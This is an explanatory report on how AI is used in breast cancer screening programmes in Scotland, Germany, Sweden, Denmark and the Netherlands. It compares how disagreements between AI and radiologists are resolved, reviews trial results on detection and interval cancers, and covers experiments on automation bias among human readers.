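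Clinicians told recalled women that AI had found an area needing further tests. The evaluation plan describes no similar conversation with women whose flags the panel dismissed. Their information sheet had also said that the readers and AI would probably not disagree "very often", although the plan's estimate was that about one in ten cases would need an extra review. Some of these women may learn about the flag only after a cancer diagnosis, when the record could become evidence in a legal claim. American researchers have tested this situation with mock jurors.

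## Germany: a warning to the radiologist who disagrees with AI

In Aberdeen, a panel of senior readers reviewed every woman whom AI flagged for recall and the clinicians did not. In PRAIM, a much larger German study, the software sent the disagreement back to the radiologist who had just cleared the woman, which took less extra work than a panel review. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reported PRAIM's results for 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 who attended 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. A total of 119 radiologists read their mammograms.

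The AI system came from the Berlin company Vara, which ran the study jointly with a university hospital, according to the University of Lübeck. Stefan Bunk, the paper's second author, co-founded the company (Vara press release, 2026).

### A tag before the reading and a warning after it

Two radiologists read every mammogram independently in the German programme. If either finds it suspicious, the case goes to a consensus conference of at least both readers and a head radiologist, who recall the woman if the suspicion persists. In PRAIM, each radiologist could read any examination either in the usual software or in Vara's viewer. With Vara's viewer, a reading went like this:

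1. The worklist showed a "normal" tag beside the examinations that AI scored as least suspicious. Vara had set the threshold to tag about 60% of them.
2. The radiologist read the images, with no AI marks on them, and decided whether they were suspicious.
3. If the radiologist chose "unsuspicious" and the AI score was among roughly the highest 1.5%, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked. Vara calls this the safety net.
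4. The radiologist either accepted the warning, which sent the case to the consensus conference, or rejected it and kept the original reading.

About 40% of examinations had neither a tag nor a score high enough for a warning. Unlike the AI systems in London and Aberdeen, Vara's used earlier mammograms when they were available.

The other radiologist saw the AI's results only if they also used Vara's viewer. They could still send the case to a conference if their colleague had rejected the AI's warning. But if both radiologists cleared the woman, she went back to routine screening and nobody else reviewed the warning.

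Eisemann and colleagues argue that showing the alert only after the radiologist has decided limits automation bias. That is a good reason for the delay, but the radiologist sees the "normal" tag before deciding, and laboratory experiments suggest that a visible AI opinion can sway readers. A missing tag is also informative. Among women whose mammograms at least one radiologist read in Vara's viewer, the 41% without the tag had 1,659 of the 1,679 cancers that screening found.

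### How radiologists responded to the warnings

At least one radiologist used Vara's viewer for 260,739 women, who formed the AI group. Both did so for 107,769 of them.

| Step | Women in the AI group |
|---|---|
| AI score high enough for a warning | 3,959 |
| Radiologist chose "unsuspicious", so the warning appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the warning | 1,077 |
| Consensus conference recalled the woman | 541 |
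| Tests found cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the warnings. The conferences then recalled half of the women whose warnings were accepted, compared with 36% of all the women they discussed. Of the women recalled after an accepted warning, 38% had cancer.

About 9% of the warnings led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 0.8% of the extra reviews in Aberdeen. Most of this gap probably comes from the operating point, because Vara's warning appeared for fewer than one in 100 women, while Aberdeen's panels reviewed one in eight. PRAIM's warnings led to 0.8 cancer diagnoses per 1,000 women, compared with 1.0 for the Aberdeen reviews, but required reconsidering only about a fourteenth as many cases.

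However, the two figures count slightly different things. In Aberdeen, the clinicians had already decided not to recall any of the women whose cancers the panel found. In PRAIM, the warning depended on one radiologist's decision while a colleague was reading the same images. The colleague would probably have flagged some of the 204 cancers anyway, since one reader often catches a cancer that the other has cleared, although Eisemann and colleagues write that all 204 would otherwise have been missed. The 204 is better read as an upper limit on the number of extra cancers found because of the warnings.

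### When a radiologist suspects a "normal" case

When AI had tagged a mammogram "normal" but a radiologist found it suspicious, the software showed no warning, and the radiologist's opinion alone sent the case to a conference. This happened with 8,032 of the 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group. The conferences recalled 1,905 of these women; 82 had a biopsy and 20 had cancer.

Only about one in 95 of these recalled women had cancer, compared with about one in six of the recalled women without a tag. Acting on the radiologists' suspicions still found 20 cancers that AI had scored among the least suspicious cases.

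AI also scored the mammograms of women in the control group, which both radiologists had reported in their usual software. Screening found 25 cancers among the 107,164 control women whom AI classed as normal. At that rate, it would have found about 36 among women tagged normal in the AI group, but it found 20. The tag may have made radiologists too ready to dismiss what they saw. But the numbers are small, and a radiologist who noticed something on a tagged mammogram could have switched software before reporting it, which would have moved any cancer into the control group.

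### Why the comparison needed a heavy adjustment

PRAIM was an observational study of a certified product in everyday use, so nobody assigned women to AI at random. Radiologists chose their software for each examination, and the researchers learned during the study that this choice often depended on the tag. Some read the "normal" cases in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest.

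They had practical reasons. Enlarging all four images together helps with difficult cases, but Vara's viewer could not do this at first. Conferences also ran more smoothly when everyone had marked the images in the same software. But the control group ended up with a higher proportion of suspicious mammograms. AI classed 53.3% of the control group's examinations as normal, compared with 59.4% of the AI group's.

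The researchers replaced their original analysis with one based on a propensity score, $e$. This is the estimated probability that an examination would be in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether AI classed it as normal. They weighted each examination in the AI group by $1-e$ and each control examination by $e$. If 90 of 100 similar examinations read by the same two radiologists were in the AI group, those 90 would count as 0.1 each and the other ten as 0.9 each, so each group would total nine. Radiologists who always used Vara's viewer, or never did, contribute almost nothing. Of the 547 combinations of radiologists in the study, 325 appear in both groups.

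| | AI group, unadjusted | Control, unadjusted | AI group, adjusted | Control, adjusted | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (+5.7% to +30.8%) |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5% to +1.7%) |
| Positive predictive value of recall | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% | +3.0 points (+1.5 to +4.6) |
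| Consensus conferences per 1,000 | 124.0 | 109.4 | 112.7 | 111.1 | +1.4% (−0.9% to +3.9%) |

The adjusted results look excellent, with one more cancer found per 1,000 women and no increase in recalls. The PRAIM sites also seem typical of Germany. They recalled 4.2% of women and found 6.2 cancers per 1,000, almost the same as the 2021 national figures in *Überprüfung der Brustkrebsfrüherkennung mittels Röntgenmammographie* (2025), a review by Germany's radiation protection office (BfS).

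But the recall result depends on a statistical model. In the unadjusted counts, the AI group had 8% more cancers and 16% more recalls. Correcting for the "normal" tags alone would widen the gap in recalls, so the reversal must come from comparing the same radiologists with and without AI. Radiologists who recalled many women anyway seem to have used Vara's viewer more, which is a good reason to adjust for who read the images.

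In one of several tests of the model, Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for individual radiologists instead of combinations and found 19.0% more cancers and 1.5% fewer recalls. In another, they ran the analysis on a placebo intervention, which should have had no effect, and found a 0.8% difference in detection. They took this as a sign that no confounding remained, but the interval around that result runs from −9.9% to +11.6%, so a bias more than half as large as the reported gain is still possible.

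Some imbalance may remain because the model distinguishes only "normal" from "not normal". Among the "not normal" examinations, 3.7% in the AI group scored high enough for a warning, compared with 3.3% in the control group. Many of the women with such high scores have cancer, so even a small excess could raise detection in the AI group, unless comparing the same radiologists removes it. If radiologists switched software after noticing something suspicious, that would instead make AI look worse. The researchers have published their anonymised data and code, so others can try a different adjustment.

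The kinds of cancer found also raise doubts. More than half of the adjusted gain was ductal carcinoma in situ, which was found in 1.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 0.8 without. Invasive cancers were found in 5.2 per 1,000 with AI and 4.8 without, which could be chance. The warnings led to only 61 diagnoses of carcinoma in situ, or about 0.2 per 1,000, so they can't easily explain the increase of 0.6. Radiologists may have looked harder at mammograms without a tag, or the groups may still have differed after adjustment. Detection of grade 3 invasive cancers was lower with AI, at 0.6 per 1,000 against 0.8. This is unwelcome, though it could be due to chance or incomplete records, since the grade was missing more often in the AI group.

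### Asking the same radiologist to look again

Sending the warning back to the same radiologist is quick. The median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations in the safety net and 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor a high score. If each warning added the 69-second difference, all 2,233 warnings would have added about 43 hours of reading time over 20 months. The radiologist already has the images open, no colleague has to take part, and a rejected warning adds no case to the conference's list.

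The disadvantage is that the radiologist judges a disagreement that they are part of. A radiologist who has just called an image unsuspicious may be reluctant to reverse that opinion, or may overlook the same sign twice. The radiologists accepted 48% of the warnings, which shows that they were often willing to reconsider. Panels in Stockholm and Aberdeen acted on a much smaller share of AI-only flags, but they were deciding on a recall. Accepting Vara's warning is a much smaller step, because it only asks colleagues to discuss the case, and the radiologists still declined more than half the time.

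A programme could instead send every warning to the consensus conference, as Lehnen and colleagues did with the highest-scoring cases at another German unit. In PRAIM, this would have added at most 1,156 cases to the 32,341 that conferences discussed in the AI group, an increase of 3.6%. If the conferences had recalled half of these women, recalls would have risen by about 5%. If the rejected warnings contained cancer as often as ordinary conference cases did, they included about 60 cancers. The true number is probably lower, because a radiologist had looked twice and seen nothing convincing. But the extra discussions would add so little work that one radiologist should probably not be able to reject a warning alone, unless follow-up finds almost no cancers among the rejected warnings.

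The conference may take a warning more seriously if a radiologist has accepted it than if the flag comes from AI alone. Stockholm's panels acted more readily on a radiologist's flag than on AI's, and in Germany an accepted warning is presented as the radiologist's own suspicion. Colleagues who don't know that AI prompted the suspicion may treat the radiologist's opinion as independent of AI's, and so count the same evidence twice if they also see AI's mark.

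The two readings are less independent when both radiologists use Vara's viewer, as they did for 41% of the AI group, because both see the same tag before they look at the images. The median reading time for a tagged examination was 16 seconds, so a cancer that AI has wrongly classed as normal may get two quick readings. When AI issues a warning, however, both radiologists receive it, and either can accept it.

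Responsibility for a rejected warning falls mainly on one person. In Aberdeen, two or three senior readers shared responsibility for each dismissal, but in PRAIM the radiologist who made the first reading also decided whether to reconsider it. The software records the warning and the radiologist's response, so a later review could trace a missed cancer to that decision.

The head radiologist at the conference hears of the case only if the other reader flags it. Under the G-BA's *Richtlinie des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über die Früherkennung von Krebserkrankungen* (2026), the national directive on cancer screening, one or more named doctors lead each screening unit and hold the mandate for the women's care. They answer for how the unit works, but they could easily miss rejected warnings unless they audit the software's records.

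### From a second look to no look at all

Eisemann and colleagues said they would use two to three years of follow-up to find out whether radiologists had been right to reject warnings. The last women in the study had their mammograms in February 2023, so three years have passed, but no follow-up results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Nobody can yet say how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were for women who developed cancer, or whether using AI reduced interval cancers.

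Use of the "normal" tag has advanced faster. In September 2026, Vara announced European certification for software that can report clearly normal screening mammograms without any radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist would read each of the remaining examinations. The company described PRAIM as important evidence for this use, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that radiologists read every mammogram in that study.

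Eisemann and colleagues only calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations that AI tagged as normal. Readings would have fallen by 56.7%. Compared with the control group, recalls would have been 15.0% lower (interval 11.2% to 18.6%) and detection still 16.7% higher (4.9% to 29.9%). The AI group's screening would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found despite the tag, or 1.2% of the total. The control group suggests a larger loss, because 2.1% of its cancers were in women whom AI classed as normal. Neither figure includes cancers that both AI and the radiologists missed.

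The certified product includes a monitoring system that tracks each site's detection and recall rates, among other signals. Vara's chief executive explained in a post on the announcement that the system returns a site to full reading by radiologists if the figures move outside set limits. This could catch a serious fault quickly. Cancers missed a few at a time would be much harder to spot, because no radiologist would have looked at those mammograms and the cancers would emerge only between screens or at the next round.

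The chief executive does not expect programmes to adopt the arrangement immediately. According to the medical website DocCheck, two independent doctors must still read every mammogram in Germany, although the 2025 national clinical guideline recommends testing AI soon, including as a replacement for double reading.

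## Southern Sweden and Denmark: AI decides how many clinicians read

In southern Sweden, by contrast, a trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used an AI score to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at Lund University randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this process or ordinary double reading. About nine in ten mammograms in the AI group had only one reader. The researchers believe it was the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening.

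### One reader or two

The AI system was Transpara, which a German unit also used to add cases to its consensus meeting. It scores each examination from 1 to 10, and each score is meant to cover roughly a tenth of examinations. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the protocol and the results for the first 80,033 women in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

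The score appeared in the worklist and beside the images. For scores of 8 and above, the software could mark suspicious areas, but radiologists first read the images without the marks. When two radiologists read a case, the second could see the first one's opinion, as is normal in the region. The software gave an extra label to the highest-scoring 1% of examinations, and the researchers instructed radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

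Lång and colleagues showed radiologists AI's result to influence how they read. They expected radiologists to become more cautious about recalling women with low scores and more alert when reading the mammograms of women with high scores. Other programmes hid the result to prevent this influence.

There is a sound statistical argument for this. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, screening found cancer in about one in 5,000 of those who scored 1 to 7, and in one in 14 of those who scored 10. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow that is 20 times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. Bayes' rule gives

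$$\text{odds of cancer after seeing the shadow} = 20 \times \text{odds before}$$

so the chance of cancer is about 0.4% for a woman in the low-scoring group and 61% for a woman who scored 10. A radiologist who ignores the score will treat the two women alike. But AI has probably already scored the shadow, so the calculation may count the same evidence twice.

### Where a radiologist and AI can still disagree

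In MASAI, the AI result did not count as a vote, so a case did not automatically go to a consensus meeting when a radiologist disagreed with it. Radiologists could refer any case to a meeting, where two of them decided together.

| Disagreement | What the protocol prescribed |
|---|---|
| A single reader suspects a case that scored 1 to 9 | The reader can recall the woman or refer her to consensus |
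| A single reader dismisses an AI mark on a case that scored 8 or 9 | No recall, unless the reader chooses to refer her to consensus |
| Two readers both dismiss a score of 10 | No recall, unless a reader refers her to consensus; in the highest-scoring 1%, they should dismiss only obvious false alarms |

In the AI group of the safety analysis, radiologists recalled 440 of the 36,815 women with scores from 1 to 9, including 114 for symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. Screening found 36 cancers among these 36,815 women, only six of them in the 30,464 who scored 7 or less.

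A second reader might have found a few more cancers. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* examined 949 cancers that two radiologists had found through screening. An AI system had scored 69 of them below 10, and only one of the two radiologists had flagged 21 of those. If either radiologist were equally likely to be the only reader, single reading of these low-scoring cases would have missed about ten of the 949 cancers, or 1%. Single reading of all cases would have missed far more, so the AI score seems to direct the second reader to the women who need one.

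A dismissed mark on a case that scored 8 or 9 is harder to defend procedurally. The radiologist had already looked at the images once without the mark, and nobody else had to look at them. In Germany's PRAIM study, a radiologist could also reject an AI warning without a colleague's agreement, but a colleague was reading the same mammogram. Screening found 30 cancers among the 6,351 women whose cases scored 8 or 9. The safety analysis does not count the marks that radiologists dismissed, so it gives no estimate of how often those dismissals were wrong.

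Radiologists disagreed with AI most visibly over the women it scored highest. They recalled 416 of the 2,875 women with the top score of 10, and 208 of those recalled had cancer. They were instructed to recall women in the highest-scoring 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 189 of 490. Of those 189, 136 had cancer, which was more than half of all the cancers found in the AI arm. Either most of the other 301 findings were obvious false alarms, or the radiologists interpreted the exception broadly.

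MASAI avoided the extra arbitration seen in London because these rules let readers settle their disagreements with AI. The published totals imply about 1,600 consensus meetings in each arm, if each meeting counted as two readings. Sending every score of 10 to consensus, as the German unit did, could have added up to 2,459 cases and more than doubled the number of meetings.

Lång and colleagues also describe giving the radiologist the final say as a practical way to meet medical and legal requirements. But for women who score 1 to 9, this usually makes one radiologist answerable for the whole decision.

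### What the randomised comparison found

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. They counted cancers diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last screen. The detection rates and the reduction in readings below come from the trial's earlier reports, as summarised in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

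| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Change in readings | −44% | – |

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. Lång and colleagues had decided in advance that AI-supported reading would count as non-inferior if they could rule out a rise of more than 20%. At the control group's rate, a 20% rise would mean about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. They chose this margin by weighing interval cancers against the reading time that AI would save. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the method narrowly passed.

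Non-inferiority therefore means that radiologists did 44% fewer readings without a large increase in interval cancers, not that AI reduced these cancers. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be chance, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases" on the basis of it. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute reduction as 0.21 per 1,000, with a confidence interval from a reduction of 0.70 to an increase of 0.28. There were also fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts only descriptively.

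The gain in sensitivity is statistically clearer (p = 0.031). Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found by screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, while only 11 fewer cancers appeared afterwards in the AI group.

If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen much further. Most of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced later, or never. Finding a slow-growing invasive tumour one round early may well help the woman, and Lund University reports that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, interprets this pattern as a sign of real benefit, not overdiagnosis.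 That is plausible, but the next screening rounds would test it better. If AI is finding cancers early, ordinary reading should find more of them in the control group at the next round.

The trial tested a whole workflow, in which AI changed the number of readers, radiologists saw its scores and its marks on some images, and a special instruction applied to the highest-scoring 1%. The results therefore don't show how much each part contributed, or whether outcomes would have been better if dismissed marks had gone to consensus. The researchers also did not run AI on the control group's mammograms during the trial, so they could not compare how radiologists handled equally high-scoring images with and without seeing the score. They stored the mammograms for later reanalysis, which might allow that comparison. Isolating the effect of the disagreement rule would take a trial in which both groups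 had the same triage and only the route to consensus differed.

Lång told the university that many Swedish regions had already begun to adopt AI-supported screening. Those regions have good evidence for the procedure tested in the MASAI trial, which used experienced radiologists, one AI system and one make of mammography machine. The trial did not test what happens if a region keeps the single reading but changes who may read alone, or hides the AI's marks.

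### Routine use around Copenhagen

The Capital Region of Denmark had started using the same AI system in routine screening in November 2021, more than a year before MASAI published anything, because it was short of radiologists. *Screening mammography*, a study of 54,808 women screened there in 2012 and 2013, shows how much sensitivity the region could lose by dropping the second reader. The first reader alone had a sensitivity of 65.6%, and the second reader and consensus raised this to 72.0%.

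In the Danish region, one senior radiologist reads examinations with a low AI score, and two radiologists read the rest without seeing each other's opinions. Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues report in *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* that "low" meant up to 5 at first and up to 7 from May 2022. MASAI used a single reader for scores up to 9, so the Danish region is more cautious about removing the second reader.

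The region also treats disagreement differently. In *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region* (Vejborg, 2026), the head of the programme describes AI as the "first reader" of low-scoring cases, and a case goes on a list for consensus if the radiologist disagrees with it. According to the University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital*, two radiologists discuss a disputed case or bring in a third, including when the disagreement is with AI. A Swedish single reader who suspects cancer can recall the woman alone, but a Danish one has to persuade a colleague first, so AI's low score has some influence on recall even though it never decides the case.

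This protects women from one radiologist's needless recall, but colleagues could also dismiss a cancer that AI has missed. Between November 2021 and December 2022 the region screened 53,438 women with low scores and recalled 215 of them. Fourteen of those recalled, or about one in 15, had cancer. Vejborg reports that all 14 had a new lesion or one that had changed since the previous mammogram. In this group the radiologists contributed information that AI lacked, because they compared earlier images and the AI system did not. That is a much better reason to keep a human reader than a general wish for supervision.

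Two radiologists can dismiss a high score. *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, shows the mammogram of a 67-year-old woman who scored 10 because AI had marked calcium in an artery. Both radiologists judged the calcium harmless, as Aberdeen's senior readers did with similar marks, and the region did not recall her.

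Lauritzen and colleagues compared the year before AI with the year after.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Recall rate | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Positive predictive value of recall | 22.6% | 33.6% |
| Share of cancers that were invasive | 84.9% | 79.6% |
| Median time since previous screen | 845 days | 993 days |

Radiologists did 33.5% fewer readings. This is the most certain result in the table because it follows almost directly from the rule. The other results are harder to attribute to AI.

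The 20.5% fall in recalls was from an unusually high rate. Vejborg gives a recall rate of 2.5% for the round that ended in September 2020, so the rate with AI is close to the region's rate with two radiologists a little earlier. The longer gap between screens also gave cancers about five more months to grow. This delay probably doesn't explain all of the rise in detection, since detection rose from 6.4 to 9.6 per 1,000 among women screened between 2.33 and 2.66 years after their last examination. But among women who had waited longer, the difference was small enough to be chance. About half of the overall increase in detection was carcinoma in situ, which raises the same worry about overdiagnosis as the MASAI results.

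A later and larger before-and-after analysis led by Lauritzen covers 270,974 women, of whom 156,151 had AI-supported screening. Sensitivity rose from 69.7% to 73.3%, and the "interval cancer ratio" fell from 30.3% to 26.7%. These are the same result expressed in two ways, because the two measures add up to 100% in each period. Screening detected 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, up from 6.5, but the figures imply that the rate of cancers appearing between screens stayed at about 2.8 per 1,000.

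That is still a respectable result for a programme meant to save radiologists' time, because it cut readings by 36% with no apparent rise in interval cancers. The result is also fairly consistent with MASAI, where detection rose much more than interval cancers fell.

### Letting AI decide alone when it is confident

Before the Danish region adopted AI, it simulated a rule that would have given AI more authority than the one it chose. In the simulation, run on 114,421 old examinations, AI alone cleared the women with the lowest scores and recalled those with the very highest, and two radiologists read the rest. Sensitivity was 69.7%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary double reading, and false alarms fell by 25%. When AI read every examination alone, at a sensitivity matched to the radiologists', false alarms rose from 2,107 to 5,825. AI did well on the lowest and highest scores and badly on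 those in between, but the region still had a radiologist read every woman's examination.

*Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, a Norwegian simulation, compared two ways of saving about the same number of readings. In the first, AI and one radiologist read every woman's mammograms. In the second, no radiologist reads mammograms that AI scores in the lower half of its scale, and two radiologists read the rest. The second found slightly more cancers, though the difference could have been due to chance. But if AI wrongly clears a woman under the second strategy, no radiologist will catch the mistake.

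Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center and colleagues looked for a better way to choose the cases that AI could decide alone. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes their simulation on 41,469 examinations from the Dutch screening programme. For each one, the AI system estimated the probability of cancer and how certain that estimate was. If the estimate was certain, the system cleared or recalled the woman by itself; otherwise, two radiologists read her mammogram as usual.

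The measure of uncertainty that worked best was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious area. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, entropy is usually defined as

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The uncertainty measure is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1 and highest when $p$ is 0.5. A low value shows only that $p$ is close to 0 or 1, and the model's prediction can still be wrong. Verboom and colleagues therefore used half of the examinations to choose thresholds and the other half to test them.

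AI decided 38% of the test examinations alone. The simulated programme recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 and found 6.6 cancers, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 under double reading. AI was also better at telling cancer from normal tissue when it was certain. Its area under the curve, the chance that it ranks a random cancer above a random normal case, was 0.96 for certain cases and 0.87 for uncertain ones. In *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Allegretto reports that Verboom told AuntMinnie that radiologists also made more mistakes on the cases AI found uncertain. Two human readers are probably most useful on those cases, so it makes sense to reserve double reading for them.

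Under this rule, AI alone would have made 19% of the recall decisions. Verboom thought it might be more acceptable for radiologists to check those recalls, because surveys show that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. The paper concludes, in a passage quoted by AJMC, that an optimised version could let AI decide alone only when it predicts a low risk with certainty, with radiologists interpreting everything else.

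AI itself recalls about 4.5 in every 1,000 women, so giving each of these recalls a double reading would add less than half a percentage point to the radiologists' workload. It would spare some healthy women unnecessary tests and allow a clinician to explain every recall. It would also avoid recalls made entirely by software, which matters under European Union rules on human oversight and automated decisions.

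But it does nothing for the women whom AI clears, who would still make up more than a third of those screened. Wrong clearances take much longer to discover than wrong recalls. The usual argument is that people should supervise the decisions most likely to go wrong unnoticed, which would mean checking clearances more than recalls. Nearly all of the saving also comes from the clearances.

In one of the Dutch cases, the first radiologist saw nothing suspicious in a 52-year-old woman's mammogram, but the second flagged some calcifications. She was recalled after arbitration and had ductal carcinoma in situ. The AI system would have classified her mammogram as normal with high confidence, and no radiologist would have read it. The cancer might never have harmed her, but if it had become invasive, there would have been no reader to hold responsible, only the programme that approved the threshold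 or the manufacturer.

Verboom's team is planning a prospective study. It will need to test the human check as well as the AI, because a radiologist may find it hard to overrule a recall marked "certain".

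## Experiments on readers who can see AI's opinion

Radiologists in the MASAI trial saw AI's score as they read, while clinicians in Aberdeen finished double reading without it. Researchers mostly study how seeing AI's opinion changes a reader's judgment by running experiments on old mammograms. They know which women had cancer, and they control what each reader sees and when.

### When AI gives the first opinion

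In January 2026, a team in Strasbourg published one such experiment, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. They used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and an AI system, Breast-SlimView, each marked suspicious areas. Four other radiologists then acted as second readers. They could accept, dismiss or add marks, and their decision was final.

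For each case, the researchers randomly chose whether the second reader saw AI's marks or a radiologist's, and whether to tell the reader who had made them. All the marks looked the same. They had set AI's operating point to match the radiologists' sensitivity, which left AI with much lower specificity.

| First reader | Sensitivity, first reading | Specificity, first reading | Sensitivity, final | Specificity, final | Agreement between readers |
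|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 83.6% | 71.5% | 85.2% | 79.5% | 80% |
| Radiologist | 84.3% | 84.5% | 90.7% | 83.6% | 93% |

Second readers disagreed with AI in about 20% of readings and with a colleague in about 7%. They removed many of AI's false alarms, but final accuracy was lower when AI had read first (80.8%) than when a colleague had (85.0%). The figures that the paper's abstract gives as AI's own results, 85.2% and 79.5%, are actually the results after the second reading.

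AI and the radiologists had found about the same share of cancers, but second readers dismissed AI's correct mark on a cancer 13 times and never dismissed a colleague's correct mark. Those 13 dismissals are enough to account for the gap in final sensitivity.

Readers knew that the mark was AI's in seven of the 13 dismissals and didn't know in the other six. The London study couldn't isolate the effect of the label "AI", but here the label seems to have made little difference. However, 13 cases are very few, and readers may have guessed the source from the kind of feature it marked.

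The researchers also found that second readers were better at correcting AI's mistakes than a colleague's. For first opinions that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when AI had read first. This could reflect healthy scepticism, but AI's mistakes may have been easier to correct. Second readers rejected 63% of AI's false marks on large, harmless calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses. The statistical model gives every mistake the same weight, whether it is a false alarm or a missed cancer.

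Second readers corrected a mistake in 13.6% of readings when they weren't told whether the first reader was AI or human. Telling them raised this to 19.1%. The study's abstract presents the increase as the effect of knowing that AI was involved, but the figures combine AI and human first readers, so they don't show that the "AI" label made readers more careful. They do support telling readers where an opinion comes from.

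### A list on which half the women have cancer

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) tested a full process of double reading and consensus on 758 examinations from Stockholm. Half the women had cancer. Three radiologists shared the reading, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with the scores and marks of Insight MMG, the system used in the Stockholm trial. The table counts a woman as flagged if either reader flagged her before any consensus discussion.

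| | Original screening | Experiment, without AI | Experiment, with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women flagged | 34% | 59% | 46% | 36% |
| Sensitivity | 64% | 84% | 78% | 69% |
| Specificity | 96% | 67% | 85% | 96% |

Even without AI, the radiologists in the experiment flagged far more women than the original readers had. Nobody had told them how many of the women had cancer, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually noticed that many did and lowered their threshold for flagging. That would be reasonable, because the same sign is more likely to indicate cancer when cancer is more common. If a faint distortion is ten times as common in women with cancer as in women without, a woman with the distortion has a 91% chance of cancer when half the women screened have the disease, but only about a 6% chance when six in 1,000 do, as in ordinary screening.

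The AI system's operating point came from ordinary screening. On every measure, the readers' results with AI fell between their unaided results and the AI's own. After consensus, readers with AI missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed without it, but they recalled 71 fewer healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this drift towards the AI's operating point from plain overreliance, which increases every kind of mistake.

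Radiologists in ordinary screening already had the same specificity as the AI system, so seeing its results would probably not have led them to recall fewer women. The experiment therefore does not show that AI would lower a screening programme's sensitivity by six points. But the two readers did make some worse decisions after seeing AI's result. They changed 168 readings from positive to negative, 57 of which were of women with cancer, and only six from negative to positive. They deferred to AI most often on subtle signs, such as distortions, and less often on calcifications or when they had seen several signs at once.

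### Deliberately wrong suggestions, and what came later

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers' experience | Correct ratings when AI was right | Correct ratings when AI was wrong |
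|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap in each row combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so it overstates the harm. The experiment also scored readers on whether they chose the exact category on a scale, and a reader can choose the wrong category without changing the recall decision.

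Experience seems to protect readers more from AI suggestions that are too high than from those that are too low. Inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) notes that readers at every level were equally susceptible when the suggestion was too low. In a 2025 experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, AI's false alarms swayed inexperienced readers a good deal and very experienced ones not at all.

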